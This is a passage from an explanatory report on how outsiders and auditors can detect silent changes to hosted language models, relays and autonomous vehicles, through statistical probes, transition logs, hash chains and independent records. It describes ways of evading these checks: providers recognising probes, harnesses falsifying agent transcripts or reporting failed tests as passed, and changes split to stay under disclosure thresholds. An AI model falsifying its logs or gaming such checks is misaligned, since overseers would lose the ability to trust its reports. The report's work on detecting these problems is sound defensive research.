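Suppose the earlier answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the later ones are "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two earlier answers match each other at two word positions, and so do the two later ones. An earlier answer matches a later one at half a position on average, so the result is 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. If the model had not changed, answers from different dates would match about as often as answers from the same date, and the result would be close to zero. This measure is called the maximum mean discrepancy, and its kernel is the rule for scoring how alike two answers are.

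Gao and colleagues tested the method on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median power was 77.4% against quantization and watermarking, which leaves a hidden statistical mark in a model's text. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples.

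"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints at which nine companies served four of Meta's Llama models. An endpoint failed only if at least half of ten repeated tests rejected a match with Meta's model at both 16-bit and full precision. An endpoint serving the model at either precision would almost never fail under this rule, but eleven endpoints did, including all of Perplexity's. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's original as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The researchers did not show the providers the results before publication, so the paper contains no confirmation from them. Together AI, which had disclosed that it quantized its models, passed every test. The paper declares that one of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI.

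Equality testing needs only the model's text output. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, which compares each answer with about 100 answers from a local copy of the claimed model. Outsiders can't use this test on models whose weights are secret, such as Claude.

### Reading the model's probabilities

A sampled token shows only the model's final choice. Before choosing, the model assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest ones, called log probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x", ask for one output token and record the log probabilities returned.

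Identical requests return slightly different numbers, partly because the server batches each request with others that arrive at the same time. The tester therefore averages several readings for each token before comparing dates. If the averages for three tokens move from −0.50, −1.20 and −2.00 to −0.53, −1.14 and −2.00, the mean absolute difference is (0.03 + 0.06 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.03. A permutation test then measures how often shuffling the readings between the two dates produces a difference at least that large.

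On five small open models, the log-probability method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It could also reliably detect the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while equality testing needed half of them to be removed. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time with log probabilities and 67% with equality testing, compared with 50% for guessing.

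Monitoring a model with one single-token request an hour costs $0.14 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for equality testing. With only one request an hour, evidence takes time to build up. The researchers' live monitor compared the latest 24 hourly readings with the previous 24, so a full comparison is possible only a day after a change.

This monitor ran on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. It flagged a change when the difference rose at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also passed a fixed minimum. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. All but three involved open-weight models, and none involved OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

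No provider confirmed any of the detected changes, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The researchers wrote to four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Twelve standard deviations rules out most random variation, but some real changes are trivial. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens differed, probably because the provider had changed how it converts tokens into text.

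The main weakness is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints that responded did. In September 2025, OpenAI also began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. This would raise the cost of one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year, which is still cheap.

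### Inputs on which the model is nearly tied

In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues introduced B3IT, a method that detects changes without log probabilities. It sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, to zero. The model then always picks the highest-scoring token, so it normally gives the same answer to the same input every time. But on some inputs, called border inputs, the top two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the servers' arithmetic decide between them. Even a slight change to the model is likely to break the tie, after which the model picks the same token every time.

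The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later collects three new answers to each. If an input has two equally likely answers and the model has not changed, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, so a single input would give many false alarms. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

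In tests on nine small open models, B3IT scored an altered model above an unaltered one 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. Equality testing cost $67 a year, about thirty times as much, to reach 88%. B3IT still reached 87% when the only alteration was a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. The method fails where the provider hides a model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first word the model produces. Testers also have to find new border inputs for each model, because inputs that work on one model are no more likely than other inputs to work on a different model.

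In a live trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches Together AI's public changelog, which shows that on 29 January 2026 the company began answering requests for one Mistral model with a larger one. This is the only finding from the four methods that a provider's own record supports. The researchers counted a change only if the answers were stable for at least four days both before and after it, so a short incident, such as the 16-hour update that made Grok echo extremist posts, would not have counted.

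### Checking a reseller

Many customers reach models through a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to other companies. A relay can save money by secretly using a cheaper model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test for this, with five probes that ask the model to make a simple choice, such as a number or a colour. Models consistently favour certain answers, and these favourites differ between models.

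The tester first collects 1,000 answers to each of five probes from the model maker's own API, then 50 to each from the relay. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of counts for each probe, and a formula combines the five results so that one strong discrepancy isn't averaged away. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048, plus up to about a dollar for the reference answers, which the tester can reuse.

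The researchers tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For each of the four models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time at this budget. The test can also identify the substitute from a list of known models, and in simulations it did so correctly 98% of the time with only five answers per probe.

However, an honest relay can fail the test. If it adds an instruction to answer in lower case or in JSON, a common data format, the distribution of choices changes even though the model is the same. With such instructions, the test rejected DeepSeek's Flash model in 99% to 100% of audits.

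A customer who compares an endpoint with its own past outputs avoids part of this problem, because settings the provider has always used affect both samples. A new setting would still trigger the test, but the customer may want to know about that change.

| Method | What the tester needs | Smallest change detected | False alarms | Confirmed by a provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality testing | Text, plus earlier answers or a copy of the model | One pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples | Set at 5% in simulations and 1% in audits | No |
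| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | One step of fine-tuning on one example | Unknown on live endpoints | No; two of four providers replied, without details |
| B3IT | Text at temperature zero, with a visible first word | One step of fine-tuning on one example | Unknown on live endpoints | One change matches a public changelog |
| Relay test | Text, plus a trusted endpoint | Replacement by a model from the same family | Set at 5%, but near 100% after some harmless changes of settings | Not tried on suspect relays |

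### Changes that touch few requests

These methods work best when a change affects every answer. A relay can make detection harder by sending only some requests to a cheaper model. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested this on conversations in which the relay replaced a random share of the later turns. After eight turns, the tester detected the replacement in every conversation where the relay had replaced all the later turns, in 78% to 79% where it had replaced half, and in 35% to 36% where it had replaced a quarter.

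*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for partial substitution. The tester uses a local copy of the claimed model to score how unlikely each answer is. An honest provider's unusual settings shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a common shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely, which probably came from another model.

When a substitute model wrote a tenth of 200 answers, TokenRhythm's test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The test raised false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits of 26 honest endpoints. An adapted version of equality testing, also allowed 200 requests, never detected the substitute. But TokenRhythm made that adaptation, and its own test almost never detected an older version of the same model in one setting.

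Much smaller shares are practically out of reach for random probes. If a change affects a random fraction f of requests, the chance that n probes meet it at least once is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Anthropic expected its hidden Fable 5 safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, it would take about 10,000 probes to have a 95% chance that at least one is affected. At one probe an hour, that would take more than a year.

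Seeing one affected answer isn't enough to detect the change. If 5% of answers are poor anyway and every affected answer is poor, the overall rate rises only to about 5.03%. A tester would need about nine million graded answers from each date to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

Even these figures are optimistic if the change depends on the content of the request. A safeguard that reacts to questions about chip design will never react to the letter "x", however often the tester sends it. Most customers would never trigger the safeguard, so probes from an ordinary account may have no chance of doing so. If the provider introduced the safeguard when it released the model, the tester also has no earlier answers for comparison.

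A fault can depend on which server handles a request as well as on what the request contains. For example, probes that reached only healthy servers would have missed Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault.

### Targeted probes

A tester who suspects a particular kind of change can aim the probes at it. If a safeguard weakens half of the answers in some field, five requests in that field have a 97% chance of getting at least one weakened answer. If poor answers otherwise occur at the same 5% rate, grading about fifteen answers from before the change and fifteen from after would usually be enough to detect it, instead of nine million.

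Chen and colleagues' study included 100 probes of this kind, all sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly. GPT-4 answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, and its refusals became much shorter, which suggests that OpenAI had strengthened its safety measures. Sending only the letter "x" might have revealed that the model had changed, but not that it had become stricter.

For agents, *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools a model chooses in a fixed set of situations. This could catch a change that matters to an agent's user even if the model's prose stays the same.

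A tester who probes for one kind of change can miss all the others. A broad, cheap monitor can run every hour, and the tester can send more expensive targeted probes when it detects a change. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using log-probability tracking this way. The monitor can't detect changes to a safeguard that its queries never trigger, so a tester worried about such a safeguard has to send targeted probes on a schedule.

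### Providers that recognise the probes

A provider could recognise a fixed probe, as Volkswagen's software recognised public emissions tests, and send it to the original model or return a stored answer. Hardly any ordinary customer sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token, so such requests stand out. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a relay could likewise evade their test by using the genuine model for its choice questions and a cheaper one for everything else.

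Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught deliberately evading probes would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This argument is more persuasive for a large model maker than for an obscure reseller. A failed probe is not necessarily a sign of deliberate evasion, though. OpenAI's 16-token minimum blocked one-token monitoring on OpenRouter, but the researchers give no evidence that OpenAI introduced it for that purpose.

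Probes are harder to recognise if they look like ordinary traffic and change often. In one of its two test set-ups, TokenRhythm sent real users' questions with the provider's default settings, as a normal customer would. *KBF* (2026) uses harmless questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, and the tester can replace them with new ones. In tests on 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that its designers counted as economically relevant, and rejected none of the 16 endpoints that served the right model.

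Changing the probes makes comparisons over time harder, because the tester needs a reference sample for each new question. The tester can solve this by collecting reference answers to a large private set of questions on the first day, then asking a few of those questions at each later check.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that if regulators judged changes by a published set of questions, a provider could keep the answers to those questions stable while the rest of the model's behaviour drifted. They suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders access to secret ones, but expect this to reduce the problem rather than eliminate it.

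### When the terms forbid testing

A tester may also be breaking the provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers, and the terms of six restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, mostly through clauses about competing products. The host Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms, even though its changelog provided the only confirmation of a B3IT finding.

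A provider is unlikely to use a competing-products clause against a company that checks the model behind the company's own product. A research group that publishes a ranking of providers is at greater risk, and losing its account would also end its series of measurements. Abraham and Bucknall propose that regulators protect people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. They would have to give this notice after taking the measurements, since a provider that knew about a test in advance could handle the probes differently from ordinary requests.

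### Changed or worse

A positive result from any of these tests shows that the answers changed, but not whether they got worse. Gao and colleagues found that, on a set of programming tasks, the statistical distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. In several cases the distance was large but the accuracy was about the same, often because both endpoints failed in different ways. For example, one returned plausible but incorrect code while the other returned nonsense.

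A tester can use equality testing to look for a loss of quality directly by replacing the rule that counts matching tokens with one that records whether each answer passes an automatic check. The test then detects changes in the pass rate and not changes in wording, but it needs far more data. GPT-4's score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between the two snapshots that Chen and colleagues compared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size, a tester would need about 1,200 graded answers from each snapshot, or around 500 if both snapshots answered the same questions. By comparison, log-probability tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning from 20 one-token answers.

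An average score can also hide changes that matter to individual users. On the medical exam, 12.2% of GPT-4's answers changed between the two versions. The score fell by only about a third as much, because the June model corrected some old mistakes while making new ones.

In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, says it is very difficult to tell in general whether the models were getting better or worse. It is easier to tell for a particular use. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code exactly as it arrived would have had many more failures with the June model than with the earlier one, while a company that stripped out the formatting first would have had fewer.

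## Records and checks that expose a change

Probes can show that a hosted model's answers have changed, but not which component changed or why. A record written when the change happens could show both. Most crash recorders, flight logs and agent transcripts were designed for other purposes, so they omit much of what an investigator needs.

### A log of transitions

A log that exposes mode changes needs an entry for every transition, with the time, old mode, new mode, cause and software version. For the lane-centring dropout in the bend, it would contain two entries.

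| Entry | Time | Old mode | New mode | Cause | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 212 | 4.0 s | Active | Stand-by | Lane markings lost | 8.3.1 |
| 213 | 9.0 s | Stand-by | Active | Lane markings found | 8.3.1 |

Recording the old mode provides a check, even though the previous entry already gives that mode. If entry 213 gave the old mode as "off", at least one transition would be missing from the log.

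Such a log takes up little space. Sampling a 64-byte record ten times a second produces 2.3 megabytes an hour, while 100 transition records of the same size take 6.4 kilobytes.

An hour without entries could mean that nothing changed or that the logger had stopped. A heartbeat, a short entry written at regular intervals whatever happens, distinguishes the two cases. If the heartbeats stop at 14:02:10 and resume at 14:02:50, any change during those 40 seconds may be missing from the log. One 64-byte heartbeat a second adds about 230 kilobytes an hour, and one every ten seconds adds about 23. If each heartbeat includes the system's current mode, it also reveals a transition that the logger failed to record.

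*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues, 2022) describes a black box for hospital transport robots. The box is a separate device with its own power supply, so it can keep recording when the robot fails. Its data goes to a central server when the robot returns to its charger. A monitor on the robot checks that the laser scanners are still sending messages.

The box also filters out readings that show no significant change, which could hide slow drift. Suppose a camera slips by 1 millimetre a day and the filter ignores changes under 5 millimetres. A filter that compares each day's reading with the previous day's never stores anything, but one that compares it with the last stored reading stores a new one every five days.

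Even a perfect transition log contains only the changes the software detects. When glare blinds a Tesla's cameras and the car doesn't detect it, there is no transition to log, and the heartbeats would keep showing that Full Self-Driving is active. A maker that wants to hide a mode, as Volkswagen did, can also leave it out of the log.

### Hash chains

Someone may also edit a log afterwards. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the cause in entry 212 from "lane markings lost" to "driver override", its hash no longer matches the one that entry 213 used. To hide the edit, they would have to recalculate the hash of every later entry.

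Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can also recalculate the chain, unless the calculation needs a secret key. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including changed, deleted and reordered entries. The check detected all 500 attempts, but the deletions came from the middle of the log. Cutting off the last few entries leaves a shorter chain that is still valid, and someone with the key can rebuild the whole chain.

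Storing the latest hash outside the system solves both problems, because that hash depends on every earlier entry. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what AI agents may do and lets operators fetch the latest hash for this purpose. According to the paper, if someone with full access rewrites the entire log, operators can detect it only by comparing the log with such an outside copy. Sending a 32-byte hash every minute takes less than 2 kilobytes an hour.

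The outside copy must also be beyond the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept within the operator's systems may show tampering but still requires outsiders to trust the operator. The techniques are decades old. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's 1991 work on timestamping documents.

### A second writer

A hash chain shows that nobody has changed an entry since the system wrote it, but the entry may have been false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent's harness, the program that runs the agent's tools and writes its transcript. They made a harness with a hash chain falsify 28 transcripts, leaving out a reply from the model in half of them and inventing a sentence in the other half, and the chain verified every time.

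Transcripts can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls and records neither the reply nor the rejection. This and one similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. Readers often miss such problems. In a test that altered one passage in each of 115 transcripts, the best AI examiner flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals.

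Dai and colleagues add a second record that the harness can't write to. One part logs all traffic between the harness and the model, and the other logs the programs that the harness starts and the files that change. A script compares this record with the transcript. Anything missing from the transcript is an omission, and anything that appears only in the transcript is an invention or an alteration. On 84 runs with a model from a third company, with the rules fixed beforehand, the script found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no clean transcripts.

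In an earlier set of runs, the script wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean transcripts when it allowed only the exceptions the researchers had listed in advance. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless feature of how harnesses store their last tool result. The runs were also short, at most seven minutes each.

The researchers then built a harness that reported a failed software test as passed, both to the model and in the transcript. The traffic log in the second record also contained the false report, but the other part of that record had stored the test program's exit code, which exposed the false report in all 11 cases.

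A second record also affects what an operator can prove. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a company that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and the mail server shows that the email went out, but the server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If that server's log is complete, this one email refutes the claim, but proving the claim requires an independent record that covers every email. Similarly, one entry can prove that a model changed between March and June, but proving that it didn't requires a complete log from someone other than the provider.

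### Comparing a vehicle with a model of itself

A vehicle's motion can reveal a change that its software did not detect. Before RVPLAYER, *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presented a check based on control invariants, which are equations that relate a vehicle's commands to its motion when it is working normally. The method starts with equations for a type of vehicle, such as a four-rotor drone, and uses data from 20 missions to find the coefficients for a particular vehicle.

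In every control cycle, the check predicts a quantity such as the roll angle (sideways tilt) and squares the difference between the prediction and the measurement. It averages these squares over a window of up to about five seconds and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The threshold for one drone was 91, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 9.5 degrees. At the end of each window, the check clears the average and restarts its prediction from the measured state so that brief disturbances such as gusts don't add up.

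The researchers tested eleven vehicles, six of them simulated. Each completed 20 normal missions without a false alarm. In 20 more missions per vehicle, the check detected every simulated attack, on average within 0.2 seconds. It added at most 2.3% to the control program's running time. With no false alarms in 220 missions, the true rate could still be about one in 75.

The check is slower to detect a change of settings than false sensor readings. The alarm took 1.1 seconds after a control gain changed by a factor of six, compared with 0.1 seconds after the motion sensors gave false readings. The delivery drone whose gain rose from 0.6 to 5.7 flew normally until it turned in a gust, so this check would probably have raised no alarm before then. The check may also miss slow drift, because a deviation that takes minutes to develop can stay below the threshold in every window.

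The model is specific to one vehicle and its software, and a heavier load changes how a drone moves, so Choi and colleagues suggest preparing a model for each configuration. They also acknowledge that an attacker who knew the vehicle well enough could, in theory, produce false readings that match the predictions.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) extended the method in *SAVIOR*, testing physical invariants on two open-source controllers, for aerial and ground vehicles. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) added recovery in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*. Their software kept six vehicles, including a real quadrotor and a real rover, from crashing while the vehicles' sensors gave false readings.

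Subtle faults are much harder to detect than attacks. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) looks for small chips in a drone's rotor blades. In cross-validation, which tests a method on data it was not fitted to, its detector caught 80% of faults with a false-alarm rate of 20.4%, compared with 55.1% for CUSUM. The paper also reports detecting 81% to 93% of damage with 5% false alarms, using a threshold taken from scores on healthy data, but the cross-validated figures are probably a better guide to performance on new flights.

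Error rates like these help explain why autopilots have conservative built-in monitors. According to *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025), PX4 and ArduPilot set theirs this way to avoid false alarms in normal flight, which makes them less sensitive to early signs of degradation.

### Checking stated rules

Runtime verification checks explicit rules while a system is running. For example, a rule might require a drone to enter failsafe mode within two seconds of its battery voltage falling below a limit. A small program watches the voltage and starts a two-second timer when it falls below the limit. If the drone hasn't entered failsafe mode when the timer runs out, the program reports a violation. This fills a gap in the transition log, because a failsafe that never starts produces no transition. The 56 rules that Kim, Ozmen and colleagues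 used to find autopilot bugs in a simulator are of this kind, and a monitor could check many of them in flight.

A rule can also compare what a system reports with an independent signal. If a car reports that lane centring is active in a bend, its steering motor should be applying force. This check would catch a motor that has stopped working, but not a blinded camera, because the software would keep steering.

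With exact readings, the monitor's mistakes come from the rules. It misses anything no rule covers, and it flags harmless delays if a deadline is too strict. When readings are noisy or possibly false, the rules have to refer to probabilities. *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a monitor that calculates an upper limit on the probability that a drone is inside a no-fly zone. It allows for false position readings whose errors are too small for the drone's own detector to catch, and its rules distinguish a persistent risk from a repeated one. In controlled comparisons, it underestimated the risk less often than two monitors based on Kalman filters.

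Some monitors can raise an alarm before the system breaks a rule. In *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance* (2026), a robot patrols an area divided into ten parts, and its uncertainty about each part grows until it returns. The monitor computes in advance which combinations of uncertainty the robot can still bring under control, and raises an alarm when the current combination is not one of them. When a robot loitered in one part of a maze, the alarm came well before uncertainty about the two neglected parts reached the critical level.

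| Check | Changes detected | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control invariants | All, in 20 attacked missions per vehicle | None in 20 normal missions per vehicle | Up to 2.3% more running time |
| Blade-damage detector | 80% | 20.4% | Not reported |
| Patrol monitor | The failed patrols in a few trials | None, with three trials per configuration | 0.3 ms per step |
| Second record for agents | 64 of 66 alterations | None in 84 clean transcripts | 1.08 to 2.78 times the transcripts' storage |

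The patrol monitor, at 0.3 milliseconds, would use about an eighth of each cycle on a drone controller that runs 400 times a second, though a patrolling robot can make decisions far less often.

### Identifying the version behind an answer

For hosted models, the simplest record is the model name that the provider returns with each answer. Customers can easily store it, and if the provider returns the snapshot's name, the record shows when an alias moves to a new snapshot. However, customers have to rely on the provider to report the name accurately.

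The content hashes that Replicate uses are harder to get wrong because they change whenever the files do. A provider with secret weights could similarly hash everything that shapes an answer, including the system prompt, the classifiers and the reasoning budget, and return one 32-byte hash with each response. Customers would learn that something had changed but not what, and an auditor with access to the files could later check the hash. Such a hash would have changed with each of the faulty Grok prompts in 2025.

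Whether a hash exposes a change depends on where the provider calculates it. A central system that returned the hash of the intended configuration would not have revealed Anthropic's 2025 misrouting fault, in which requests reached the wrong servers. To reveal such a fault, each server would have to calculate the hash from the software it was running.

Providers can also release changes in stages by sending a small random share of requests to the new version first. Both versions then receive the same mix of work at the same time, which gives the provider the control group that Vanik lacked. Detecting a rise in poor answers from 5% to 6% takes about 8,000 graded answers from each version. A 1% trial on a service with a million requests a day would collect that many answers in a day, although a program would have to grade them.

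A staged release is itself a silent change if the provider doesn't label which version produced each answer. During the release, two versions run under one name, and a customer's results may vary for no visible reason. Like other changes that affect few requests, it would be hard to detect with outside probes.

### Deciding which changes to disclose

A provider with complete internal records still has to decide which changes to disclose. Laws and codes often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without defining them. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the European Commission's guidance gives an indicative threshold based on computing power, which mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to the software around a model. They propose three triggers.

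| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | An edit to a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, routing, tools or the reasoning budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

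The component trigger would have covered the lower default reasoning effort in Claude Code, if it applies to the program around a model as well as to the service. It would also cover edits to Grok's prompts, although a company can disclose an unauthorised edit only after noticing it. None of the triggers would clearly have caught the caching bug in Claude Code, because Anthropic didn't know about it and short test prompts would not have set it off.

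Providers can game the thresholds by keeping the answers to known test prompts stable or by splitting a large change into small ones. If the limit were 5 percentage points per update, five updates that each raised the refusal rate by 4 points would raise it by 20 without any of them exceeding the limit. Measuring every update against the last fully evaluated version would catch the combined change.

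The component trigger is harder to game because it has no threshold. But outsiders can't see most edits, so enforcement would depend on the provider's own log. An auditor would need some assurance that the log is complete. A company that adjusts its filters every day would also publish 365 notices a year, and customers might stop reading them.

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, extra audits and loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and retesting products. They claim only that such duties are compatible with fast-moving industries, not that AI carries the same risks.

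### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26, as adopted in 2024, require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

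- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products

These articles do not cover many of the systems in which silent changes have caused trouble. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own approval rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that the reform also exempts products under the Machinery Regulation, including many robots, from direct application of the Act. The Commission may add AI requirements under that regulation instead. A general-purpose coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Where Article 12 applies, it addresses unlogged changes but does not require the provider to tell users about them.

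The article also doesn't list the fields that a log must contain, and leaves this largely to technical standards. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European logging standard from May, has a section on events that may indicate a substantial modification, and others on storage, log protection and privacy. The international draft ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging more generally. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one was open for comment. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists publication for June 2027, which would leave companies less than six months before the first deadline.

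A working group at the IETF, which writes internet standards, is drafting requirements for agents that include tamper-evident audit records. The draft has no legal force. Zhao notes that its minimum fields cover the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. More generally, Zhao finds that such documents specify what a system should record, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

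### Privacy, cost and security

These records can hold sensitive information. A transition log with times and positions shows where a car has been, and an agent's transcript may contain medical details or passwords. The aiAuthZ system stores such contents in encrypted form and includes only a hash of them in the chain. An operator can later erase the contents while the chain stays valid and still shows what the system decided and when. Investigators would then lose the text of the session, but they could still make Vanik's counts of file reads and edits if the log stored the type of each action separately.

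Hashes don't hide short, predictable contents well, because anyone can hash every possible phone number and look for a match. Adding a random number to each item before hashing it prevents this, as long as the operator stores the number with the contents and erases both together.

Overhead is a stronger objection to logging in vehicles than on servers. US policy guidance said that automated vehicles should record, at a minimum, all information relevant to an event. Cooper and Levy reply that logging uses computing power that the car also needs to control its movements, so heavy logging could make it drive worse. They want rules that state how much detail is enough to reconstruct an event. A transition log avoids most of this conflict because it records so little, and a separate recorder like the hospital robots' takes over much of the remaining work. The second record for agents takes more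 space. It needs 1.08 times the storage of the transcripts it checks, and took 2.78 times in the researchers' tests because they kept every rewritten version of some files.

Disclosure can also help attackers, which was Anthropic's reason for hiding its Fable 5 safeguard. Attackers who see a notice that a filter has changed know when to try again. A provider could immediately publish the date and a hash, and give the details only to auditors, or to everyone after a delay. Attackers would still learn the date, but customers whose results got worse that week could see that the filter had changed.

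A connection that sends log copies outside the system may also let an intruder in. A vehicle can reduce this risk by using a link that only transmits, or by uploading its log when it is parked. If it waits until it is parked, a crash may destroy the entries since the last upload, so the vehicle could transmit the latest hash during the journey and upload the full log afterwards. The hash can't restore lost entries, but investigators can use it to check whether the log they receive is the one the vehicle wrote.
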